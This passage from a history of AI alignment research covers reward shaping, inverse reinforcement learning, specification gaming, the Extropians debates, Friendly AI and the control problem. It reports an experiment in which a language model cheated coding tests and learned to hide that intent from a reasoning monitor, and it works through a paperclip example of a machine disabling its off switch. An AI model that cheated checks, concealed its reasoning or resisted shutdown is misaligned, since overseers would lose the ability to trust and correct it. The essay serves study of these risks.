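| Walks straight to the goal | 2.97 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Stands still at distance 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

With the potential-based bonus, only the goal reward differs between the rows, so walking straight to the goal is best.

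The same method would let a chess programmer reward captures. The potential could be the value of the program's pieces minus the value of its opponent's, and zero once the game is over. The program would gain points for taking a queen but lose any lead in points when the game ended. Since both sides start with equal pieces, the bonuses over a whole game would add up to zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the best behaviour in some environment. *Reward Shaping* credits Evan Porteus with finding a similar transformation in 1975. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later proved that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the program with estimates of how good each action is, so how much it helps depends on how good the designer's guesses are. Klassen points out that the ideal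 potential is the true long-run value of each state, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for the program to learn.

The theorem keeps the designer's hints from distorting the original reward, but it doesn't help if the original reward is wrong. It would have stopped the bicycle from circling, because the original reward was for reaching the goal, which is what Randløv and Alstrøm wanted. It would not have helped Sims, whose basic measure of walking was speed, or the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who asked for as many bottles as possible.

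### Working out the reward from behaviour

If people are bad at writing down what they want, a machine might infer it from what they do. Russell raised this problem in 1998, and two years later he and Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is the best possible and looks for the reward that would make it so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. Maes and Kozierok's mail agent only copied its user, but a machine that has inferred the purpose of an action can pursue it in situations where it has no example to copy.

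For a world with a limited number of states, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit. Call the action the person takes in each state $a_1$. A list of rewards $R$, one for each state, fits the behaviour if

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

$P_a$ is a table of the probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by carrying on as before. The condition therefore means that no other action would lead, on average, to better states.

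A great many rewards meet this condition. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero and the condition holds, whatever the person does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses this case to explain why behaviour alone can't identify the reward, since someone who doesn't care what happens has no reason to act differently. Less trivial rewards fit too. A man who walks to the same café every morning may want the coffee, the walk, or a chat with the owner.

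The 1999 theorem adds infinitely many more candidate rewards, because adding a potential-based bonus to the true reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, since the best behaviour also stays the same in any other environment. The ambiguity in the café example is more serious. If the man went there for company, a robot that has inferred that he wants coffee will make him a cup at home on the day the café closes, and he will still lack company.

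Ng and Russell used the word "degeneracy" for the problem that many different rewards can explain the same behavior. To choose among them, they looked for a reward under which the person's actions score much higher than the alternatives, and they favored small, simple rewards. This method selects a reward, but the selection is no evidence that the person has those preferences.

More varied observations are a better remedy. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied people whose choices are partly random but favour better actions. They proved that an observer can recover such a person's reward, apart from a constant, by watching the person pursue it in sufficiently different environments. For example, the observer could begin by watching the man on a day when the café is shut. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general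 terms how different sources of data can each remove some of the ambiguity.

The method doesn't help if people act against their own interests, because it treats whatever they do as a sign of what they want.

### Did these researchers see a danger to people?

The experimenters don't seem to have seen these exploits as a reason to worry. Sims treated them as a debugging matter, and called relying on them a lazy and often amusing way to find faults in a simulator. His web page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, lists a video of "bloopers" in which the creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating". He considered it a benefit of evolution that nobody had to understand how a creature worked, whereas Wiener had worried about designers failing to understand learning machines. Feldt's braking experiment gave him the idea of using evolution to test software.

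Randløv and Alstrøm described the circles as a fault in their reward function, and Sutton and Barto's warning was practical advice to designers. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests using the method to learn a skill from an expert or to discover what a natural system is trying to achieve. Neither use is about safety, although Russell later made inferring people's preferences central to his work on value alignment.

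This was a reasonable attitude at the time. A simulated bicycle can't hurt anyone, and a researcher who saw it going in circles could change the reward and start again. Weld and Etzioni did write about harm to users in these years, but their softbot planned its actions and didn't learn from a score. Still, Wiener had had to invent his bottle factory, while by 1998 real programs had done exactly what their makers asked for and not what they wanted. Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking among AI safety problems in 2016. The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, published in 2018, added a discussion of risks that retells "The Monkey's Paw" and credits Wiener.

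### Passing the test

A researcher can correct a bad score only after noticing that something is wrong. Sims could see his creatures fall over, and Feldt's results were implausibly good. Another anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected is more troubling, because the failure was hidden from the test meant to catch it.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his system tested the mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test's inputs as random as those in the normal environment, but organisms evolved to use their speed-ups only part of the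 time, and some passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a language model that researchers at OpenAI trained on programming tasks and scored with automatic tests. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run, and it often stated the plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learned to hide its intent while still cheating, so its reasoning made it seem better behaved than it was. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

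## How did mailing-list writers turn the warnings into a design problem?

Researchers whose simulated creatures cheated could change how they were scored and run the experiment again. In the same years, people on an internet mailing list were arguing about a machine that its makers might have no chance to correct. At first they mostly asked whether such a machine would be good without being designed to be. By 2003 two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, agreed that it would not, and that its builders would have to get its goals right before switching it on.

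### The Extropians list

The Extropians were a group, mostly American and largely libertarian, who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Their mailing list started in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes about 130,000 surviving messages, written by 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects that include Mars, nanotechnology, morality, AI and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson all wrote there. Wikipedia also lists Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among the notable members, but doesn't show how much either of them wrote.

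Outsiders can't read roughly the first five years of the list. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. Wei Dai, a programmer who had put a copy of the archive online, pointed out that it included messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* reports that much of today's debate about AI risk was already in the archive by 1996. Members may have worked out these ideas on the list before then, or taken them from books such as Drexler's and Moravec's.

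### "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he joined the argument. He recalls in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had found Vinge's idea in a library copy of *True Names* and knew at once how he would spend his life. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

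The essay opens with a calculation, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

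On these assumptions, speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson's 1998 objection to Vinge applies here too. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, there is no runaway.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology. In a March 1999 message quoted by den Otter (1999), another list member, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected the war before 2015 and a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself until it surpassed people, in about 2020. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore proposed to finish the AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Neither the war nor the seed AI came by the dates he had predicted.

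The haste also depended on a belief that the machine would turn out to be good. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, written about a decade later, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had used in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, no action is better than any other, so this possibility can't affect what anyone should do.
3. If it does, people have failed to find the meaning, and a superintelligence could find it for them.
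4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

It was no objection that the machine might wipe out humanity. Either that would be right, or nothing was right and no one had grounds to complain.

The argument leaves out a third possibility, that people's lives matter enormously to people but give a machine no reason to protect them. Yudkowsky later identified his mistake as assuming that whatever people mean by "right" must also be able to motivate any mind that works it out.

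Other people had already suggested both halves of the plan. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Good's 1982 remark that, since philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine and ask it. Moravec had argued in 1988 that civilisation needed intelligent machines, despite their dangers, to protect it from other disasters.

### Would a clever machine be good?

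In December 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, questioned this belief on the list. He pointed out that some very intelligent people were also very wicked, and he saw no reason why that should change above some level of intelligence. A superintelligence might well recognise what was good, but its motives would determine whether it acted on that knowledge. He wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives and a moral system that valued human survival.

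Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong. A machine that valued human survival highly but defined "human" too rigidly might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to change themselves, or even to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers should make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set.

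The example is good, and its misstated goal is much like that of Williamson's robots. But Yudkowsky's alternative has the same weakness, because "look for the correct answers" is also a goal, and somebody has to specify what makes an answer to a moral question correct.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day, proposing to define a moral system that gives great weight to human survival and then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He admitted that a mistake might be fatal, but thought safeguards could reduce the risk. One example was a clause that let people overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat as early as possible, before the truck picked up speed.

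A third member, who signed himself Zenarchy (1998), asked why anyone would rush to build a machine they couldn't control. Yudkowsky was less confident than he sounded. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote to Zenarchy on 7 December that he had once predicted that superintelligences would be ethical, and had been happy until he admitted that he "had no idea what 'ethical' meant". He still thought that any attempt to constrain superintelligences would end in disaster.

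When the argument resumed in February 1999, Billy Brown, another member, worried that a machine's values might drift. It might start with the rule that harming people is wrong, extend it to all living things, and end up blowing up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom (1999) suggested giving the machine the desire to interpret its values as its makers had intended. This improves on Asimov's laws because the makers no longer have to foresee every misreading. But they still have to build that desire into the machine, and Minsky had warned in 1984 that people's intentions may themselves be ambiguous.

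Bostrom also asked Brown by what standard a machine would decide that its fundamental values needed changing. He argued that any reason to change a value must come from a more fundamental value. Yudkowsky (1999) took the more radical position that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goals at all, and advised programmers to leave initial goals out. Bostrom (1999) answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who feels nothing and still wants to defeat the enemy.

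On 1 March Bostrom (1999) quoted Yudkowsky's best counterexample, that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. Bostrom could reply that converts are following a deeper value, such as a wish to know the truth, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against that. Human values probably aren't as neatly ordered as Bostrom's theory requires, and the values of a machine that learns may not be either. This doesn't support Yudkowsky's hope, though, because if a machine's values drift, there is no particular reason to expect them to drift towards kindness.

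### How a machine could act like an enemy without malice

These exchanges contain most of a two-part argument that people who worry about AI still use. Yudkowsky put it briefly to the economist Bryan Caplan, who published their exchange (Caplan 2016).

The first is that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding actions that bring about a result, and the same skill can serve opposite results. A programmer can make a strong chess program good at losing by reversing the sign of its score. Caplan, who was sceptical of the danger, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

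Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly understands that an act is wrong has at least some motive not to do it. If that is true of every possible mind, a sufficiently intelligent machine might become good after all. Bostrom's examples of wicked geniuses don't refute this, because those people may not have truly understood that their acts were wrong. But philosophers have disagreed about the theory for centuries, so it is too uncertain to risk everyone's life on.

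The second part is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being stopped. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It makes 1,000 a day and has 100 days left to run, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will decide to switch it off tonight. It could spend one of those days disabling the switch. The table shows the expected number of paperclips.

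| What the machine does | Owner wants it on (90%) | Owner wants it off (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 100,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Disables the switch | 99,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |

Disabling the switch yields 9,000 more paperclips, which gives the machine a motive even if it doesn't fear death or resent its owner. Good's 1970 paper and *Terminator 2* had left out the motive. The machine has the same reason to acquire steel, electricity and money, which also help it make paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version, such a machine doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms it could use for something else. A machine with a misstated goal can therefore behave as if it had aims of its own.

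The word "almost" is needed because some goals are too limited to create much of an incentive. In the example, if the chance of being switched off were below 1%, the machine would do better to keep making paperclips. It must also know about the switch, be able to disable it, and care about nothing that would count against disabling it. So the argument identifies an incentive that a designer has to remove, but it can't be used to predict how any particular machine will behave. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Steve Omohundro published a general version of this second part in 2008, in "The Basic AI Drives".

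### The Singularity Institute and *Creating Friendly AI*

*The Plan to Singularity* had called for a charity that would start with one or two full-time programmers. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins). *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the purpose stated in the institute's tax returns: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute therefore began with the aim of building such an AI itself. It later became the best-known source of warnings about AI, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

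On 15 June 2001 the Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a plan of almost three hundred pages for making that machine safe. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He wrote that a solution couldn't depend on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI improved. It also had to work without force, since people might not be able to restrain the machine. This second condition rules out relying on Turing's off switch or Drexler's sealed laboratory.

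Yudkowsky called Skynet and the agents in *The Matrix* obviously unfriendly, but he was more interested in a machine that nobody would call evil. Sceptics liked to imagine an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It turns the solar system into a computer to work on the proof and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story shocks people only because they can all see that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that whatever they use to make that judgment is in their heads, and that a machine that fully understood it wouldn't make the mistake.

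As Bostrom had pointed out in 1998, a machine must also be motivated to act on what it understands. The first of the design's three main ideas for achieving this was to make Friendliness the machine's only ultimate goal, so that everything else, including its own survival, would matter to it only as a means to that goal. Yudkowsky thought selfishness and resentment were products of evolution, and that a machine would have neither unless somebody built them in.

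The second idea, which he called external reference semantics, was that the machine should treat its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside itself, and treat what its programmers told it as evidence about the right goal. The third was that the machine should examine how it got its goals, so that it could disregard a programmer's typing error even though the error was part of its code.

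The second idea changes the paperclip example. Suppose the machine's goal is to make only as many paperclips as its owner really wants, and the owner switches it off only if more would be useless. If the machine leaves the switch alone, the expected number of useful paperclips is 90,000. If it disables the switch, it makes 99,000, but there is a 10% chance that all of them are useless, so the expected number falls to 89,100. Leaving the switch alone is now the better choice. The danger goes away because the machine is uncertain about its goal and assumes its owner knows better.

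That is probably the best idea in the book, but it works only while the trust lasts. A machine that becomes sure of what its owner wants, or thinks the owner is confused, has a reason to disable the switch again. In some cases Yudkowsky wanted it to overrule people. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong". From the outside, its programmers could hardly tell such a machine from one that had gone wrong. Nobody ever built the design, so no experiments show how it would have behaved.

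### What Yudkowsky later rejected

Yudkowsky now tells readers to treat anything he published in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He explains this most fully in a series of essays from September 2008. In one of them, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* he still expected a superintelligence to discover the true morality, and that Friendly AI was a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having the plan helped him change his mind, because he could then doubt the old belief without giving up on the Singularity.

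But he changed his strategy very little. Although he had concluded that AI could be dangerous, he still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money. He also repeated his old arguments against government control, and the contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign beside both "Regulation" and "Relinquishment".

Yudkowsky gave up his old plan in late 2002 or soon afterwards. He had come to picture a superintelligence as a powerful process that pushes the world towards whatever its goal specifies, with no wiser self inside to notice that the goal is foolish. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet". He kept the aim of Friendly AI but no longer thought that a good guess at a design was enough to start building.

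He recalled these events years later, and warned in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he didn't trust his memories and found his old writing too painful to reread. The surviving messages support the outline of his account and show that his doubts began early. In December 1998 he admitted that he didn't know what he meant by "ethical".

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented beneath the 2008 essay that the new strategy was risky too. He thought anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things. They would also finish after less careful competitors and so have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness couldn't be added to a finished machine: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

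Legg was right about the race, because the leading systems came from companies, including DeepMind, and the Institute never built one. But another commenter pointed out to him that building the machine first is pointless if it turns out badly. The Institute changed its mission in 2007. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

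### Hibbard's happy faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a different solution in a 2001 article and his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Programmers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, instead of writing down what was good. They would then build the result into more powerful machines as a reward function, so that those machines learned to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard also wanted the public to demand laws requiring such values in intelligent machines.

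This proposal was much closer than *Creating Friendly AI* to something an engineer could try, because reinforcement learning already existed. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky objected that the machine would learn to value the signs of happiness. In the training pictures, a smile nearly always belongs to a person. A superintelligence could make things that never appeared in training, such as molecule-sized smiley faces, and fill the galaxy with them if they earned the same reward.

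Hibbard answered that a machine clever enough to do this would certainly be clever enough to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human being. It would, but it might have no reason to act on the difference, because its reward would still come from whatever the recogniser classified as happy. Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking had shown the same pattern on a small scale.

Hibbard's answer is stronger if the recogniser improves along with the machine and people can correct the recogniser's mistakes. But then the safety comes from the correction, and a machine built to maximise its reward has a reason to prevent any correction that would reduce it. Even a perfect recogniser wouldn't be enough, since Williamson's robots could tell who was unhappy and used brain surgery to make them happy.

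### Bostrom's path to the paperclips

Bostrom had begun with forecasting. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) he made a generous estimate of the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. That comes to about $10^{17}$ operations a second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure in "The Universal Robot". He still concluded that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

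The 1998 paper has little on control. Bostrom remarked that people would probably build such machines even if nobody could guarantee that the machines would never harm people. In *What is Transhumanism?*, an introduction to the movement that favours using technology to transform human beings, he described possible futures "ranging from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life".

Nick Bostrom examined extinction systematically in "Existential Risks" (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He then ranked the ways this life might die out suddenly, in rough order of likelihood and mainly to provoke discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down third,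 and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. His example of the fourth, similar to one in Yudkowsky's book, was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device.

"Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Bostrom published in 2003, describes a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into factories. Yudkowsky had used paperclips as an example in a message to the Extropians that March, and it isn't clear whether he or Bostrom thought of it first. In 1998 Bostrom couldn't see why anyone would build his park-bench machine, but by 2003 he thought someone could build something like it by accident if they chose its goal carelessly.

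In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also applied his old argument that a machine has no reason to change its most basic values. If its makers choose a bad goal, the machine will resist every attempt to correct it. It will protect a good goal just as firmly, since it would no more want to become hostile than a kind person would want to take a pill that made them cruel. The first choice of goal is therefore extremely important, which is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw the danger as a design problem. Bostrom still saw a case for building superintelligence soon, because it could help people survive the other dangers on his list.

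### Does it all depend on a sudden takeoff?

The first choice of goal matters most if one machine gets far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubted from the beginning that this would happen, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in 2008 and again in person in 2011. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes Hanson's main objection. He expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task eventually, but he found it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from weaker than one person to strong enough to take over the world.

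One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. The tools were excellent, but his laboratory didn't leave the rest of the world behind, because other people copied the ideas and improved them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains that used them, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking. He offered the human brain as a precedent, because it isn't very different from a chimpanzee's but has had enormously greater effects.

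*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that nobody in the early 2000s should have been very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many possible counterarguments. Events so far also fit Hanson's picture better, since several companies have reached similar abilities within months of one another, after years of work and at enormous cost. A local intelligence explosion could still come later, once machines do most of the research.

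A slow takeoff would reduce the danger of a misstated goal but not remove it. People would have time to notice mistakes in weaker machines and correct them. But they might come to depend on many machines whose goals were all slightly wrong in the same way.

### Did transhumanism decide the conclusions?

Other critics object to where the ideas came from. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, the Extropians and several later movements under the name "TESCREAL" and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the dream of a technological utopia drives the race to build human-level AI and lets its supporters overlook harm to people alive now. New Statesman (2025) applies a similar criticism to Yudkowsky personally. In its reading, he starts from the thought that "people die, therefore the world is not good",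 and his early work treats a future of $10^{87}$ digital minds as a way to increase the total good.

There is good evidence that these beliefs shaped the group's plans. *The Plan to Singularity* includes "no interference from politicians" in its safest path, and Yudkowsky later described his early attitude as a love of technology absorbed in childhood. But those beliefs made him want to build the machine as soon as possible, and he became afraid of it only as he gave some of them up. Wiener, who held none of these beliefs, had reached much the same worry about misstated goals in 1960. The paperclip argument doesn't depend on $10^{87}$ future minds either, since a machine that used up the Earth would kill everyone now alive.

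Gebru and Torres also argued that engineers need a defined purpose to test a product against, and that a system meant to do everything has none, so they recommended building systems with narrow, well-specified tasks. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Yudkowsky and Bostrom rarely considered narrow systems in the years this section covers, probably because they thought somebody would build the general machine anyway.

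The Extropians themselves disagree, despite their shared background. In a comment at Roots of Progress, Max More, who led the movement, called the precautionary principle "disastrous" and described the rule he had devised to oppose it. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The two met online with two other veterans of the list in January 2026, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that they were still debating what AI would bring.

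## When did universities take up the question, and who named it the alignment problem?

Very few academics joined the arguments on the Extropians list. Weld and Etzioni had written about safe softbots in 1994, but university AI departments mostly ignored the control of advanced machines until about 2008. By the end of 2016 the leading textbook discussed it, thousands of people had signed a letter about it, and the University of California, Berkeley, had a centre for it. The problem got the name "alignment" at the end of 2014, although two researchers had used the word in much the same sense in 2002.

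### Why so few academics worked on it in the 1990s

Some people in the field had already thought of the danger. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them computer scientists, met on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. The group's list of risks included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", city networks that disregard human values, and cut-throat international competition. But John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", thought it was too early to speculate, and the group didn't call for any action in its joint conclusion.

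The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, also published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field (*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 1973). Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were roughly evenly divided between expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that.

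The researcher Katja Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next thirty years (*Michie and overoptimism*, 2015). We therefore have only indirect evidence of what AI researchers thought in the 1990s, but it suggests several reasons for their silence.

One reason was money. Michie first wanted to call the 1972 meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and his early plans covered only threats. By the time he set the final agenda, the title was milder, and he knew that a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to turn British funding away from his research. The group ended up listing benefits as well as threats. Powell thinks the threat to Michie's funding may explain the change, and calls the group disingenuous for claiming that it was too early.

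AI researchers of the 1990s had just been through another funding collapse. John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some of them had avoided the name "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Researchers who were afraid to promise thinking machines had even less reason to warn people about them.

Many also doubted that such a machine was near, or had stopped trying to build it. In 1995 Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in *AI Magazine* that AI had moved from programs with general abilities to specialised ones that did a single job well. He hoped the field was about to turn back. Until then, researchers building specialised programs, such as ones that read handwritten postcodes, had no practical reason to think about a takeover.

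The subject was also associated with fiction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on AI and human extinction, cites the British astronomer Martin Rees. In 2003 Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil on or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. He was writing a book about threats to civilisation, so he was not an unsympathetic reader.

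Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex was one of the few academics to write a book on the ethics of AI in the 1990s. His *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (1996) covered the legal, moral and ethical issues AI raises. In 2000 Whitby and Kane Oliver published a paper on how to avoid a robot takeover. They granted that the idea might sound absurd but argued that people needed better reasons to dismiss it. They concluded that a takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable.

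A less obvious reason is that no one was responsible for choosing a machine's goal. In an essay for OpenMind, a site run by the Spanish bank BBVA, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI researchers studied how to achieve objectives and took the objectives as given. Economists, statisticians and control engineers did the same. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine was easy to dismiss as fantasy, but taking objectives as given also explains why experimenters treated a creature that fell over instead of walking as just a bug to fix.

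Russell was an exception, at least in that he asked the question. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he recalls a David Lodge novel in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everybody agreed with them. They have no answer, because they have been thinking about winning the argument. Russell saw that he could ask AI researchers the same thing. Their field had always aimed to build machines with human-level intelligence or better, with "little or no consideration" of what would happen if it succeeded.

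Russell and Peter Norvig ended their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section called "What if we do succeed?" They mentioned both good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion. Students all over the world could therefore come across the question in the 1990s.

### From Omohundro to the open letter

In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that without special precautions, a robot whose only goal was to play good chess would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He expected almost any machine that pursues a goal to have drives to improve itself, act rationally, keep its goal unchanged, survive, and acquire resources (Burden et al.).

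Yudkowsky had made similar arguments on mailing lists. Omohundro put them in terms that academics already used. By then, much of AI research treated a program as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value. Using these terms made the argument easier to take seriously but easier to attack, because people usually don't choose their actions this way, and it isn't clear that an intelligent machine must.

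At about the same time, the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), looked into such fears. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control. It recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and doing more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems so that these systems would surprise people less.

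That recommendation was sensible whether or not the panel was right about the explosion. But hardly anyone had done research that could help the panel judge what was likely.

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published the same year, had a section on the ethics and risks of AI. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), lists the risks. The first five, which get a paragraph or two each, are lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of being unique, harmful uses and a loss of accountability. The sixth, which gets much more space, is that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

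Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a far wider audience. Bostrom, who by then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, called it "the control problem". Much of the book is about obvious solutions that fail. Suppose someone tries to prevent the endless paperclip factories of his 2003 paper by telling a machine to make exactly one million paperclips and stop. The machine can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes success very slightly more probable, and nothing in the goal outweighs that gain, so the machine turns the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

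A designer could prevent this particular failure by telling the machine to stop once it is 99% sure. Bostrom would presumably have replied that the designer thought of this fix only after hearing the story.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It included the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Thousands of people signed it, including Russell and Horvitz, whose sceptical panel had taken place six years earlier. The letter was mild enough that people who disagreed about superintelligence could all sign it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

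Some of the sceptics had worked on getting machines to do what people want. Andrew Ng, who had proved the 1999 theorem on safe bonuses with Russell, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 "call to arms", asked the AAAI's fellows in 2016 when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years and 25% said it would never come. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts saw no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, answered that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right about what he had asked, though most of the fellows probably saw no emergency.

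*Timeline of AI safety* dates two more steps to 2016. Amodei and colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning and named five problems:

- harmful side effects, such as a broken vase;
- reward hacking;
- supervising a system when checking its work is expensive;
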